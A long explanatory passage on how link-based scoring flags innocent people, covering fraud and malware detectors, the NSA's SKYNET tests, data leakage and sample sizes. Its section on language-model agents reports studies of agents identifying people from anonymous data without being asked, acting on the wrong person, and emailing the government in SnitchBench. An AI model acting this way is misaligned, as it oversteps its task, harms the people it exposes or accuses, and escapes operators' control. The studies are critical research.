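Microsoft's TITAN uses a form of neighbour averaging. In the largest of 12 regions that Freitas and Gharib examined, which had 5.7 million items and 21 million links, TITAN's precision was 96% and its recall was 92%. Each figure averages the results for malicious and harmless items, so if TITAN classified nearly all the harmless items correctly, it caught about 84% of the malicious ones. In the weakest region, where recall was 76%, it would have caught about half. Freitas and Gharib's main results don't include a false positive rate.

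### Why people are harder to score than files

A security company can run a suspicious file in isolation and see what it does. The result becomes a new label, which improves later scores. Investigating a person takes much longer and often ends without an answer, and finding nothing doesn't prove that the person is harmless.

Labels for harmless files are also plentiful. On average, 58% of the items in TITAN's regions started with a harmless label and 3% with a malicious one, so the program had about 19 fixed innocent scores for every fixed guilty one. Screening from a watchlist is more like the five-person network before anyone vetted Ruth, with few or no people labeled innocent.

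TITAN's links also expire quickly, whereas Jonas's link to his brother Emil is permanent. In the settings Freitas and Gharib published, a link to an internet address lasts at most 12 hours, because attackers soon switch to other addresses.

A company can usually restore a file it blocked by mistake, and Symantec's other tools could correct most of Polonium's errors. Wrong blocks can still do harm. Removing an essential file may stop a computer from working, so Tamersoy and colleagues called even a false positive rate of 0.1% "prohibitively high". In the invented city of a million people, that rate would flag about 1,000 innocent residents. Restoring a file is much easier than making up for a lost job or a month in detention.

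### Shoppers who used the same shop

Fraud detection is a closer comparison because it scores people. *PromoGuardian* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) studied customers of Meituan, a Chinese online retailer with more than 470 million users. Organised groups were buying subsidised goods to resell, or faking sales so that local shopkeepers could collect cashback. Many participants were ordinary customers, sometimes friends or relatives of the organiser.

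PromoGuardian links two customers if they buy the same product on the same day and share something else, such as a shop, a location, a group chat or a discount link. The more often this happens, the stronger the link. A graph neural network then learns which links matter and picks out the 1.2% of customers who look most unusual. Finally, the program flags people with strong links to those customers. It does this in a single pass, so suspicion can't feed back between linked customers.

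On a data set of 5.7 million users, the program had 91% precision and 70% recall. It correctly flagged about 86,000 fraudsters and wrongly flagged 8,431 people, roughly 0.15% of innocent customers. Staff had checked only a sample of the unlabelled groups, so these counts are partly estimates. The results are still strong evidence that links can identify people who act together.

Li and colleagues examined the ten shops with the largest groups of wrongly flagged customers and found real fraud at all ten. The customers at each shop were an innocent cluster around a seed, linked to the fraudsters only because they had bought from the same shop, often at the same time. Of these customers, 92% had bought the popular products that the fraudsters wanted, which typically include oil, milk and beer, and 79% had made fewer than five purchases.

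Most of them suffered no penalty, because Meituan checks how often flagged customers buy and how much they spend before it acts. When Li and colleagues applied those rules to all the wrongly flagged customers, only 479 were rated medium risk or higher, so the check cleared about 94% of them. This is the study's best argument for using a link score as a lead.

Rival programs also wrongly flagged people for having many connections. FRAUDAR, which looks for unusually dense groups of connections, had a precision of 47% on the same data, and it wrongly flagged some legitimate dealers with many transactions. PromoGuardian's weakness is small groups. In the largest groups of missed fraudsters that the researchers examined, 85% of the misses involved groups of fewer than ten people. Meituan can tolerate those misses because small groups cost it little, but a terrorist cell may have only five members.

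Li and colleagues also ran PromoGuardian on live transactions for a week and reported a precision of 93%. They counted a flag as correct if Meituan's own risk rules agreed with it, so the figure measures agreement between two systems. The program blocked about 72,700 transactions a day and saved about $28,000 a day, or 38 cents per blocked transaction. With sums this small, a customer who was wrongly blocked might only miss out on some cheap cooking oil.

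### When a score is a probability

Neighbour averaging gave Mara 0.5 once Ruth was vetted. When Emil was the only person labelled, the random walk gave her 0.14 and belief propagation gave her 96%. Her links were the same and she was innocent each time, so these scores can't all be her probability of being a smuggler, and they only rank people.

Calibration turns scores into probabilities by adjusting them until they match what happens. Among people with a score of 20%, about 20% should turn out to be threats. TITAN uses temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. It chooses T to fit labelled items that it kept aside. With TITAN's average T of 0.26, raw scores of 0.6 for malicious and 0.4 for harmless become a 68% probability that the item is malicious. The scaling does not change the order of the items.

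Microsoft recalculates T for every region and every run because a setting that fits one network may not fit another. A score that is correct for one group of people may also be wrong for another. Suppose a score of 50% is correct among airport staff under investigation, 2% of whom are smugglers. If the links are equally informative in a population where one person in 12,500 is a smuggler, someone with the same score has about a 0.4% chance of being one.

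Calibration also requires known outcomes, including for people nobody stopped. To check a score of 1%, an agency could investigate 1,000 people who received it and, if the score is accurate, expect to find about 10 threats. If it found 10, the true share could still plausibly be between 0.5% and 1.8%. Few agencies could gather that many reliable outcomes for terrorism, so they can usually use the score only to rank people.

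The screen should show an uncalibrated score as a rank, such as "link rank 14 of 2,900", rather than as a probability, such as "threat probability 83%". After calibration, it can show a probability, along with the population and date of the test. It should also show how much of the score comes from links and how much from conduct, as Bourazas and colleagues' tax model does when it divides each firm's score between the firm's own figures and each kind of link.

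A buyer can look for all three faults by entering the five-person network into a vendor's program. The buyer first runs it with Emil as the only seed and notes the scores. Next, the buyer removes the friendship between Mara and Lena and checks whether Jonas's score changes. The buyer then restores the friendship, gives Lena ten harmless customers, and checks whether she moves up or down. Finally, if Ruth's score is anywhere near Emil's, the program is spreading suspicion through the whole group.

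## What language-model agents do with links

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools such as a search box, a file reader and an e-mail account. The model writes a request to use a tool, software carries it out and adds the result to the model's text, and this repeats until the model writes an answer or reaches a limit on steps. Unlike a scoring program, which applies one formula to everybody, the agent reads records in ordinary language, and what it finds in one record affects which record it opens next.

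Suppose the airport asks such an agent to assess Mara. Her link to Emil can raise the suspicion against her at every step:

| Step | What the agent does | How association can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Looks up Mara's name, address and employer | The request already mentions Emil, or a record about him comes up first |
| Merge records | Decides whether "J. Keller" on the lease is Jonas | The agent picks the Keller with a brother on a police list |
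| Follow contacts | Opens the files on Jonas and Emil | The agent continues until it reaches somebody on a list |
| Write | Summarises the findings in a paragraph | "Shares a flat with" becomes "associate of" |
| Recommend or act | Advises refusal, or suspends the application itself | The file has nothing about Mara's conduct, so the link decides |

### Searching until something turns up

An agent with no fixed stopping point can connect almost anyone to a listed person. In the invented city, about a third of the residents are within two hops of the seeds, and practically everyone is within three. If the agent stops only when it reaches a listed person, the chain it reports provides no evidence.

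Trying many kinds of record has the same effect. Suppose an agent checks 30 kinds of connection, such as old addresses, schools, flights and phone numbers, and each links 2% of innocent people to someone on a list. If the checks are independent, 45% of innocent people will have at least one hit. A summary that reports one hit but omits the 29 empty searches makes a common coincidence look rare. The operator should fix the searches and the hop limit before the agent starts, and the summary should give the number of searches next to the result.

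The first result an agent sees in a search also affects its answer. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models in 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 short documents and a known answer. One experiment swapped the order of two search results, one supporting the right answer and the other a wrong one. Putting the wrong one first made nine of the ten models choose the wrong answer more often, by 8 to 66 percentage points. For the tenth, too many responses were missing to tell. When the models received all the evidence at the start, its order had no detectable effect on nine of them. The two set-ups differed in other ways too, but the result is some reason to give an agent the whole file when it is short, as Mara's is.

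In another experiment, the user began by suggesting a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 42 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 21 for GLM-5, while three of the Claude models lost none. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse because it came across the contrary evidence much less often, whereas GLM-5 came across it as often as before but still made more mistakes. *Failing to Falsify*, a 2026 paper on confirmation bias, also examines how models choose which evidence to test, rather than how they interpret evidence they already have.

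The question "Is Mara involved in Emil's smuggling?" suggests an answer in this way, unlike "What do the records show that Mara did?" Telling the agent to look for contrary evidence is a less dependable remedy. Xiao and Yu found that such instructions could make a model open more of that evidence but become less accurate. Their documents were about 17 words long and did not concern suspects, so an agency would have to test any instruction on its own model and files.

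Most of the models were also less likely to change direction after ten fruitless steps than after a neutral history of the same length. The drop was under 20 points for most of them, but 64 for Qwen3-Next. An agent that has spent ten steps on Emil's relatives may therefore keep investigating them when it should be checking Mara's work record.

### Picking the wrong person

An agent can choose the right tool and still act on the wrong person. Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, gave five models 60 office tasks with ambiguous targets, such as e-mailing "Alex" when several people had that name. The agents never chose the wrong tool, but those set up to act directly chose the wrong person, document or account in 24% to 26% of runs. An evaluation that checked only the choice of tool would have missed these errors.

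These tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower. The researchers also tested a gate that blocks an action until the agent has matched each name to one specific record, and makes the agent ask if it hasn't. The gate eliminated the wrong-target actions, but the agents completed fewer tasks because they asked more often. That tradeoff is worthwhile when an agent has to identify which J. Keller signed a lease.

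Agents can also identify people from anonymous records. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated a well-known attack on Netflix's anonymised film ratings. An agent received a few of one customer's ratings, with some scores and dates altered, and had to find that customer among 1,000. Given two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time and Claude 4.5 53%, compared with 56% for the original hand-built method. In a separate test, a Gemini agent with web access read 40 anonymous search histories and named 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence.

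The agents sometimes identified people without being asked. In one set of tests, the user wanted an ordinary analysis of two small tables, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Exactly one person appeared in both tables. Claude 4.5 identified that person in 77% of cases and GPT-5 in 13%. A privacy instruction cut Claude's rate to 7% and reduced its success at the requested task only from 97% to 92%.

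In threat assessment, this means an agent can create a link that no record contains. Given a tip about "a baggage handler who rides a red motorbike", the agent may attach a name, which puts everyone that person knows one hop from a suspect. The study counts correct identifications but gives no rate for naming the wrong person, and Ko and colleagues left the case of near-identical people for later work. In their Netflix and two-table tests, the right answer was also always somewhere in the data. The baggage handler may not be in the airport's files, in which case any name the agent supplies is wrong. An inferred identity therefore needs a confidence figure as much as any other match does.

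### Finding a story in coincidences

Agents also make mistakes when they write the assessment. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced mistakes in research reports written by teams of agents. In a system called AI-Q, 71% of the sampled output from the researcher component contained mistakes, compared with 31% for the orchestrator, which coordinates the other components. Agents that summarised a single document generally made the fewest mistakes. A screening system could therefore summarise the lease and the family record separately before combining the summaries.

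An error is harder to catch when each statement in a summary is true but the connection between them is invented. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) measured the tendency to invent such connections in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*. They gave nine models three tasks adapted from psychology, running each task 100 times per model, and recruited 100 people for each task.

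The first task gave 26 statements about one group of animals in a fictional forest and 13 about another. For each group, 69% of the statements described good behaviour. The participant then chose a teammate from one of the groups. Since the groups behaved equally well, the choices should split about evenly. People chose the group with fewer statements 46% of the time, but the models chose it 15% of the time. The second task was similar, but it gave news about two companies and asked which to invest in. People chose the company with less coverage 40% of the time and the models 31%.

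Further tests on four of the models suggested that the amount of information caused the preference. Most of the preference disappeared when the groups had equal numbers of statements. When the numbers were unequal, the models usually chose the group with more statements, even if its record was slightly worse. An agent comparing two applicants with equally good records may therefore prefer the one with the longer file.

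The third task is the closest to link analysis. In one story, an administrator notices a sudden jump in e-mails between the boss and a coworker, and the next day learns that a promotion has been refused. In the other, the families of three construction company owners stay at the same bed and breakfast, and later all three companies raise their prices. People and models rated how connected the events were from 1 to 7, where 4 meant uncertain. People averaged 4.34 and the models 5.37. The models varied widely. GPT-5.2 averaged 6.24, while a small DeepSeek model averaged 4.14, which was lower than the average for people.

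In the explanations the researchers analysed, two small open models, Llama and Gemma, often inferred a close relationship from frequent contact and treated events that happened close together as cause and effect. An investigator reading a call log can make the same mistakes.

Mai and colleagues then changed the evidence. In the contrary version, the boss had decided on the promotion before the e-mails increased, and the owners had set their prices before the visit. In the direct version, records showed that the coworker had influenced the promotion committee and that the owners had agreed on prices during their stay.

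| Model | Contrary evidence | Ambiguous evidence | Direct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.60 | 5.89 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.55 | 6.24 | 6.98 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.62 | 5.94 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.67 | 4.58 | 6.70 |

The models do respond to evidence, and respond strongly when it counts against a connection. But in the middle column, GPT-5.2 rated a suggestive coincidence less than one point below a documented agreement. If it treated Mara's file the same way, proof that she was abroad during the smuggling would help her a great deal, but a file with no evidence either way would count against her almost as much as a confession.

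Asking the models to reason step by step reduced their average rating on the two stories from about 24% above the human average to 11% above it. A more specific reminder told models to list other explanations, weigh the evidence on both sides and acknowledge uncertainty. It lowered Llama's rating from 5.94 to 4.90, Gemma's from 5.12 to 3.80 and DeepSeek's from 4.14 to 3.44. The researchers tried this reminder only on those three small models, so its effect on a model like GPT-5.2 is unknown. An agency would also have to check that the reminder doesn't lower the rating when a connection is real.

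The study has other limits. Its newest model dates from December 2025. Nobody knows the true answer to the two stories, and a reasonable person might well suspect builders who meet and then raise their prices together, so the midpoint of 4 and the human average are both debatable standards. Four models gave similar results on eight more stories, about matters such as scholarships and insurance claims, and their averages over all ten stories ranged from 4.54 to 6.17. But no model was asked to accuse anyone of a crime. The study is good evidence that many models read too much into coincidences, but it doesn't show how many innocent people an agent would flag.

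### What decides when the file is thin

A thin file has few records and little or nothing about the person's own conduct. Mara's file contains a lease and somebody else's family record. Two audits from 2026 suggest what a model relies on when a file is thin.

*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how eleven models assigned invented emergency calls to one of five priority levels. It used 15 pairs of calls, each in both English and Mandarin. The two calls in a pair differed in only one detail, such as whether the caller mentioned a turban, said the suspect was a Black man, or described a woman instead of a man. Each model received every call 30 times in each language, which produced 19,800 answers in total.

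In the six pairs about violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage-taking, the detail shifted the priority by an average of 0.015 levels. In the other nine, where the call left it unclear how serious the matter was, the average shift was 0.207 levels. Every shift of half a level or more came from those nine. These shifts occurred even though the instructions had told the models to judge only by what happened and whether a suspect or immediate danger was present.

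The shifts went in both directions. When a man left a backpack at a subway station and walked off, signs that he was Muslim raised the priority by an average of 0.39 levels in English. When a man stood near a monument for half an hour, similar signs lowered it by 0.23, mostly because of a few models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered it by 1.7 levels in English and by 2 in Mandarin. Describing a man who followed the caller home as Black also lowered the priority in English. An auditor who looked only at the average across all the calls would miss much of this, because the increases and decreases partly cancel out. A lower priority is also an error if it leaves the caller waiting longer for help.

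The audit tested demographic details, not links, but it is reasonable to expect a similar effect from "lives with the brother of a listed man". If Mara's file recorded her carrying a parcel of rifle parts, her flatmate would hardly affect the recommendation. Without such evidence, a minor detail can decide it.

Her address is another such detail. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, asked seven models to rate from 1 to 10 how safe it was to walk alone at night in 186 neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles. Given only map coordinates, six of the models gave nearly the same rating everywhere. Given the neighbourhood's name, the models gave ratings that varied much more and broadly followed recorded violent crime, so the name was informative. But the ratings also reflected a stereotype. GPT-4o-mini would rate a Los Angeles neighbourhood that was 78% Hispanic 1.14 points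 less safe than one that was 11% Hispanic and had the same crime and income.

All seven models showed this penalty in Los Angeles, including when the researchers compared 28 pairs of neighbourhoods with similar crime rates. In Chicago, the share of Black residents and the crime rate rise together so closely that the data could not separate their effects. When the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini each neighbourhood's true crime ranking, the penalty shrank somewhat in Chicago and persisted in Los Angeles, so adding a correct statistic to a file may not remove the bias.

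Nguyen and Lin conclude that hiding the name is no solution, because it would remove the accuracy along with the bias. That is right for a model that rates streets, but the accuracy matters much less when a model judges a person. Smugglers are so rare that Mara would almost certainly be innocent even if her neighbourhood had three times the usual share. A screening program therefore loses very little by leaving the name out once it has finished matching records.

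An agent, like a scoring program, should be able to return "no usable evidence", so that it does not have to base a recommendation on just a flatmate and an address.

### Using a model to check the link

A model that reads text can also examine the evidence behind a link, which a program that only counts links cannot do. In *L2IR*, Guo, Weng and colleagues (2026) built such a check for fake reviews on Amazon and Yelp. The check is needed because a link to a fraudster does not always make a user more likely to be one. About 12% of the Yelp users were fraudsters, compared with an average of 9.6% among users linked to a fraudster, a lift of about 0.8. In the Amazon data, 6.9% of users were fraudsters, but the share was 16.7% among users who had reviewed the same product as a fraudster and 5.1% among those who had given the same star rating as one in the same week.

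Fraudsters produce this pattern by surrounding themselves with innocent users. L2IR first gives every user a risk score, then picks up to 4,000 links that join a user scoring above 0.8 to one scoring below 0.2. For each link, a language model reads both users' reviews and writes a report on how their behaviour differs and what the link probably means. The report must also cover counter-evidence and uncertainty. The system turns the reports into numbers for a final round of scoring, which helps it distinguish links that support a suspicion from links that mislead.

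With training labels for only 10% of users, L2IR scored 60.9% on the Yelp data, against 58.8% for the best rival. On the Amazon data, it scored 87.5%, against 86.2% for the best rival. The scores average precision over different levels of recall. L2IR also improved all nine existing detectors that the researchers combined it with. These gains are mostly modest, and they come from the whole system, which also profiles each user's behaviour and trains on its own most confident predictions.

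L2IR is a promising but untested remedy for guilt by association. It is designed mainly to catch fraudsters who hide among innocent users, and the main results do not show how many innocent users it clears. Its prompt also identifies which of the two users is the suspect and includes both risk scores, which resembles the suggested answer that misled several of Xiao and Yu's agents. Its default model is a small Llama, from the same family as the one that gave the ambiguous stories 5.94 out of 7.

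A version for screening people could hide the scores and list status, and give the model only what the records say about the two people and the link. In Mara's case, the model would receive a lease with two names on it and have to generate other explanations for the shared lease. The operator could let the answer weaken a link but never strengthen it, so that an invented explanation could not raise anyone's score. A wrong explanation could still hide a real accomplice, so the operator would also need to measure missed threats.

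### Acting on a suspicion

An agent with an e-mail account can pass on an accusation before anyone reviews it. *How often do LLMs snitch?* (Willison, 2025) describes SnitchBench, a staged test by the developer Theo Browne. In one version, models received a fictional drug company's internal documents, tools for writing logs and sending e-mail, and an instruction to "act boldly" in service of their values. The prompt strongly encouraged them to report someone but did not tell them to. The models contacted the government in 78% of runs. Four of them, including Claude Opus 4, did so every time, while o4-mini did so in just over a quarter of runs.

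The planted evidence was also strong enough to justify an alarm, since the documents described orders to destroy data and at least 12 concealed deaths. The test measures how readily a model reports apparent wrongdoing. It does not measure how often a model reports an innocent person, and nobody in the documents was under suspicion merely for knowing someone. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4 warned that such behaviour could misfire if an agent had "incomplete or misleading information", and a thin file made up mostly of links fits that description.

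No published study appears to have measured how often an agent falsely accuses someone because of a link, though the studies of coincidences, dispatch calls and neighbourhood names make the risk plausible. A paired-case test, which compares an agent's answers on two files that differ in a single link, could measure part of that rate.

In the meantime, the operator can withhold the tools for sending messages and suspending applications, so that the agent can only recommend. This gives limited protection if reviewers tend to defer to the agent, so an auditor should also check its work. The auditor can read the complete logs of 50 finished assessments, starting each from the request. For each one, the auditor notes whether the request suggested an answer, counts the searches that found nothing, and traces each sentence of the summary to a record. The auditor then applies the association check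 used for seed lists, to see whether the recommendation still has any support without the links.

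## Measuring the error rate before use

An agent's logs can show why it flagged someone, but to find out how often it is wrong, a tester has to run it on known threats and known innocents and count the mistakes. In June 2012, analysts at the National Security Agency presented such a test of SKYNET, a program that searched Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda's couriers. Their leaked slides report very low error rates, but the test was too weak to support those rates.

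The NSA analysts who described SKYNET wrote that they looked for people who used their phones the way couriers do, and that they used no "call chaining", which means following calls outward from known suspects. The program compared 80 features of each phone's use, covering travel, daily routine and social contacts. The Intercept (2015), which published the slides, gives examples from a second presentation, including trips from Peshawar to Lahore and back, frequent swapping of SIM cards, and phones that only receive calls. SKYNET was therefore a pattern search in Jonas and Harper's terms, but tests of link-based programs can fail in the same ways.

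The analysts had seven phones that belonged to couriers. They trained the program on six of them and 100,000 random Pakistani phones, whose users they assumed were innocent, then checked how the seventh scored. They repeated this for each courier phone. Their first method compared each phone with the couriers' average behaviour. When they set it to miss half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 20% of the random phones. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, cut this to 0.18%. Adding phones from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier" cut it to 0.008%.

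The agency wanted to search 55 million phones, so even these rates imply many mistakes:

| False positive rate | Wrong flags among 100,000 phones | Wrong flags among 55 million phones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 180 | 99,000 |
| 0.008% | 8 | 4,400 |

The slides include no estimate of the number of couriers. If 1,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers and the program found half of them, precision would be about 0.5% at the higher rate and 10% at the lower one.

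### What seven couriers can show

The analysts chose the 50% miss rate, so a buyer can't use it to estimate how many couriers the program would find once in use. With seven phones, that rate means finding three or four. If a program finds four of the seven, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 90%. Even finding all seven would not prove much, because a program with a true recall of 65% would do so one time in twenty.

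The false positive rate is also less reliable than it looks, because the analysts set the cut-off at the median courier's score. A single atypical courier could have changed the rate a lot. Their other measure, mean reciprocal rank, is the average of one divided by each hidden courier's rank. Adding the extra phones cut false positives by a factor of more than 20 but worsened the mean reciprocal rank from about 1/10 to 1/14. Such conflicting results are unsurprising with only seven cases.

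The 100,000 random phones give a better estimate, but a low average error rate can hide a 100% error rate for one occupation. If the program flagged all 4,400 long-distance traders in the country and nobody else, a tester would expect eight wrong flags in 100,000.

Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, had such a job and had interviewed Osama bin Laden and other militant leaders. His phone probably had the highest score among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. On their slide, the analysts called him a member of al-Qaeda and gave his number in TIDE, the classified database behind the US watchlist. Zaidan "absolutely" denied being a member. Letters from bin Laden's compound indicate that al-Qaeda regarded him as a journalist it was comfortable dealing with, and the slide contains no evidence for the label. He already had a TIDE number, so the suspicion did not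 start with SKYNET. But the analysts used his high score to show how well the program worked, when a careful tester would have listed him as a possible mistake.

They were also encouraged that 21 of the top 500 phones were already under surveillance. Chance alone would have produced fewer than one, so SKYNET was picking out the sort of people the agency was watching. According to The Intercept, these included suspected members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, but also members of Pakistan's intelligence service. Like Meituan's 93% precision, the result measures agreement with earlier suspicions. The slides report no investigation of the other 479.

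Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group made the best-known criticism. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) quoted him as saying that the agency's assessment was "completely bullshit" if it used the same records to train and test the program. This is too harsh for the couriers, because the analysts held each of their phones out of training in turn. The slides do not describe a similar split of the random phones. If the program trained on the same 100,000 phones that it then scored, it had already learned that those phones were innocent, and it would make mistakes more often on the remaining 54.9 million. Ball was milder in SC Magazine, where he said that random forests are a good method but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate.

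Some reports connected these error rates with US drone strikes, but no public evidence shows that strikes were based directly on SKYNET's scores. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considered it much more likely that human analysts used such scores as one source among several. ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015) supports this a little, since the slides it describes list "analytic triage" alongside the automated analysis. Zaidan sued over his supposed place on a US "Kill List". In *Zaidan v. Trump* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted for the sake of argument that he was on a SKYNET list but found any connection to the Kill List speculative. The court ruled only on his allegations, before any evidence came in, so the ruling does not settle how the agency used the scores. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize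 A Terrorist?* also noted that the agency might have refined or abandoned the program since 2012. These points weaken the claim that SKYNET chose targets, but they do not make the error rates any more reliable.

### When linked people fall on both sides of the test

Leakage happens when information from the test reaches the program during training, making the program look more accurate than it is. It happens easily with link data because people are connected in groups. If a tester puts four members of a cell in the training data and the fifth in the test data, the program can identify the fifth just from their links to the other four.

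The effect can be large. Suppose a tester in the invented city knows all 100 members of the violent group, labels 80 as seeds and asks the program to find the other 20. Each member has five contacts in the group, so a hidden member has a 99.98% chance of knowing at least one seed, and the one-link rule appears to find everybody. In real use the police know only 20 members, and the same rule finds 68.5% of the other 80.

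How to split the data between training and testing depends on what the program is for. To test whether it can extend a group that the police partly know, the tester should reveal only as many members as the police would know. To test whether it can find unknown groups, the tester should keep entire networks out of the training data. A program meant for a new city should be tested on a city that is not in its training data, and one that will run next year should be tested on a later period than its training data covers.

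*Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) describes splitting Bitcoin transactions by time. The researchers trained on time steps up to 34, validated on steps 35 to 41 and tested on step 42 onward. The share of illicit transactions fell over time, which a random split would have hidden.

Training on test records can also inflate a program's score, even when their labels are hidden. *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026) identifies this as a leading source of leakage in earlier tests on Bitcoin data. Programs had trained on a network that included transactions from the test period, so they could adapt to those transactions in advance. The researchers removed them from training. They left one small leak by using all the labelled data to put the features on a common scale, but they measured its effect and found it no larger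 than random variation. A tester should therefore measure a suspected leak instead of assuming that it ruins the result.

Labels added after the date being tested can also distort the result. *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (2026) points out that leakage depends on when test labels become available to a model as inputs. Suppose the police arrest Emil in May and add his brother Jonas to the watchlist in June because of the arrest. To find out whether the program would have flagged Emil in April, a tester has to use the watchlist as it stood in April. An agency that overwrites its watchlist every night cannot run this test, so it should keep dated copies.

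Leakage can account for all of a program's apparent skill. One program that predicts which proteins interact had reached 97% accuracy on a common data set. *Towards a more accurate and reliable evaluation of machine learning protein–protein interaction* describes how Bernett and colleagues retested six such programs on seven data sets. When they kept similar proteins from appearing in both training and test data, every program did about as well as guessing.

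### Payroll fraud and its innocent twins

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (*Payroll Fraud Detection in Synthetic HR/ERP Graphs*, 2026) built a test that splits the data by whole organisation. They generated artificial records for 36 organisations, with employees, suppliers, bank accounts, addresses and phones, and planted frauds among them. In one type of fraud, a new employee's wages go to an account held by an existing employee's emergency contact. The program must identify which existing employee is secretly involved with which new employee or supplier. The learning programs used 12 organisations for training and tuning, and the test used the other 24, which contained 483,912 possible pairs, 576 of them planted frauds (0.12%).

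Each planted case has a twin, an innocent case with the same links. The twin of the wages fraud is an employee whose pay goes to a relative for ordinary family reasons. The two differ only in their records. The innocent case usually has an authorisation on file and a relationship declared on time, while the fraud usually has gaps. Some honest people forget a form and some fraudsters file nearly every one, so even a perfect reader of the records would make mistakes.

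Personalised PageRank, the random-walk method, performed very differently on two measures in this test. The first is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent pair. PageRank's AUROC was 0.993, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

For each fraud, average precision takes the share of frauds among the pairs ranked at or above it, then averages those shares over all the frauds. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores roughly the base rate, here 0.0012. PageRank scored 0.093.

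The gap comes from the base rate. An AUROC of 0.993 means that, on average, 0.7% of the 483,336 innocent pairs, or about 3,400, rank above any given fraud. The walker spends most of its time near the guilty employee, so that employee's relatives and housemates rank far above strangers. Chen and colleagues observe that PageRank finds the colluder's neighbourhood but not the colluder. A buyer who sees only the AUROC would expect an almost perfect system.

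Comparing each group of frauds only with its twins removes this advantage. PageRank's AUROC then fell to 0.501, the same as tossing a coin.

The twins exist because of a mistake in the first version of the data. One neural network had reached an average precision of 0.997 on it, and such high scores prompted Chen and colleagues to look for a shortcut. They trained simple models that could see the links but none of the records. One model only counted how many links of each kind people had, yet it separated the frauds from innocent look-alikes with an AUROC of 0.990. The programs had learned to recognise traces left by the software that planted the frauds, such as an extra emergency contact for the guilty employee.

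In the second version, the same code produced both the frauds and their twins. Models given only links now scored between 0.493 and 0.514 on the twins, so the shortcut was gone. The network that had scored 0.997 dropped to 0.673 on the new data.

The best program used decision trees that combined the records with paths through the links. It reached an average precision of 0.823 overall and an AUROC of 0.853 on the twins. Hand-written rules based on the records reached 0.796 on the twins, although they missed nearly all colluders at the end of long chains. A query that only followed chains of links scored 0.500. Links were useful for finding candidates, but the records were needed to tell the guilty from the innocent. This fits the two-step search in the city example, though Chen and colleagues did not test a system that does the steps separately.

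A test with one innocent twin per fraud is also easier than one with a realistic ratio. When Chen and colleagues counted each twin eight times, the average precision of a leading neural network on three-hop frauds fell from 0.501 to 0.126. In the invented city, the one-link rule flags about 53 innocent contacts for each hidden member it finds.

The choice of innocent people in a test can affect the result as much as their number. Chen and colleagues recalculated how well the hand-written rules would rank new employees and suppliers if only 1% were fraudulent. Average precision was 0.089 if the added innocent people looked as suspicious as those already in the test, and 0.538 if they looked ordinary. A vendor can therefore improve a result sixfold by adding innocent people who don't look suspicious.

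All of this data is synthetic. The same generator produced the training and test organisations, and Chen and colleagues chose the rates of fraud and missing paperwork. They also assumed that identity matching was solved, except in a test where they deliberately broke some matches. When 40% of identifier links failed, the best program's average precision on four-hop frauds fell from 0.646 to 0.116. They did not test false merges, which are more dangerous for an innocent person. The study is good evidence about how to build a test, but its scores do not predict how many real employees a payroll department would wrongly accuse.

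### How many innocent people a test needs

If a program makes no mistakes on 1,000 innocent people, its false positive rate is probably low, but how low? With a false positive rate of p, the chance that all n innocent people pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. So a tester who sees no errors can say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below

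3 ÷ n

A limit of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires 30,000 innocent people and not a single error. It would still allow 100 wrong flags in the city of a million, or 5,500 among SKYNET's 55 million phones. If errors do occur, the tester needs more people to support the same limit:

| Innocent people wrongly flagged in the test | Upper limit on the false positive rate | People needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
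|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5 ÷ n | 105,000 |

The tester has to choose the sample size in advance. Someone who keeps adding people until the error rate looks good can get a good result by luck.

The rule also assumes that people's results are independent. In link data they rarely are, because one bad seed or one busy shop can produce dozens of wrong flags at once. If people come in groups of m, the sample is worth only

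n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent people, where r measures how alike the results are within a group, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 200 workplaces of 150 people each and an r of just 0.05, the 30,000 people count as about 3,550, and the limit rises to about 1 in 1,200. The tester can estimate r from the mistakes of an earlier version. Chen and colleagues dealt with the same problem by calculating their margins of error from the 24 organisations, not from the 483,912 pairs.

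A random sample contains few of the people a link-based system is most likely to get wrong. The tester should add a separate sample for each group of such people, such as journalists, defence lawyers, shopkeepers, and relatives of listed people. If a sample of 300 people from one group produces no errors, the tester can be 95% confident that the error rate for that group is below about 1%.

Measuring recall requires a set of known threats. A set of about 100 gives an estimate with a margin of error of ten percentage points either way, and about 400 reduces that to five. An agency with only seven can report the program's results on them, but that is too few for a useful estimate of recall.

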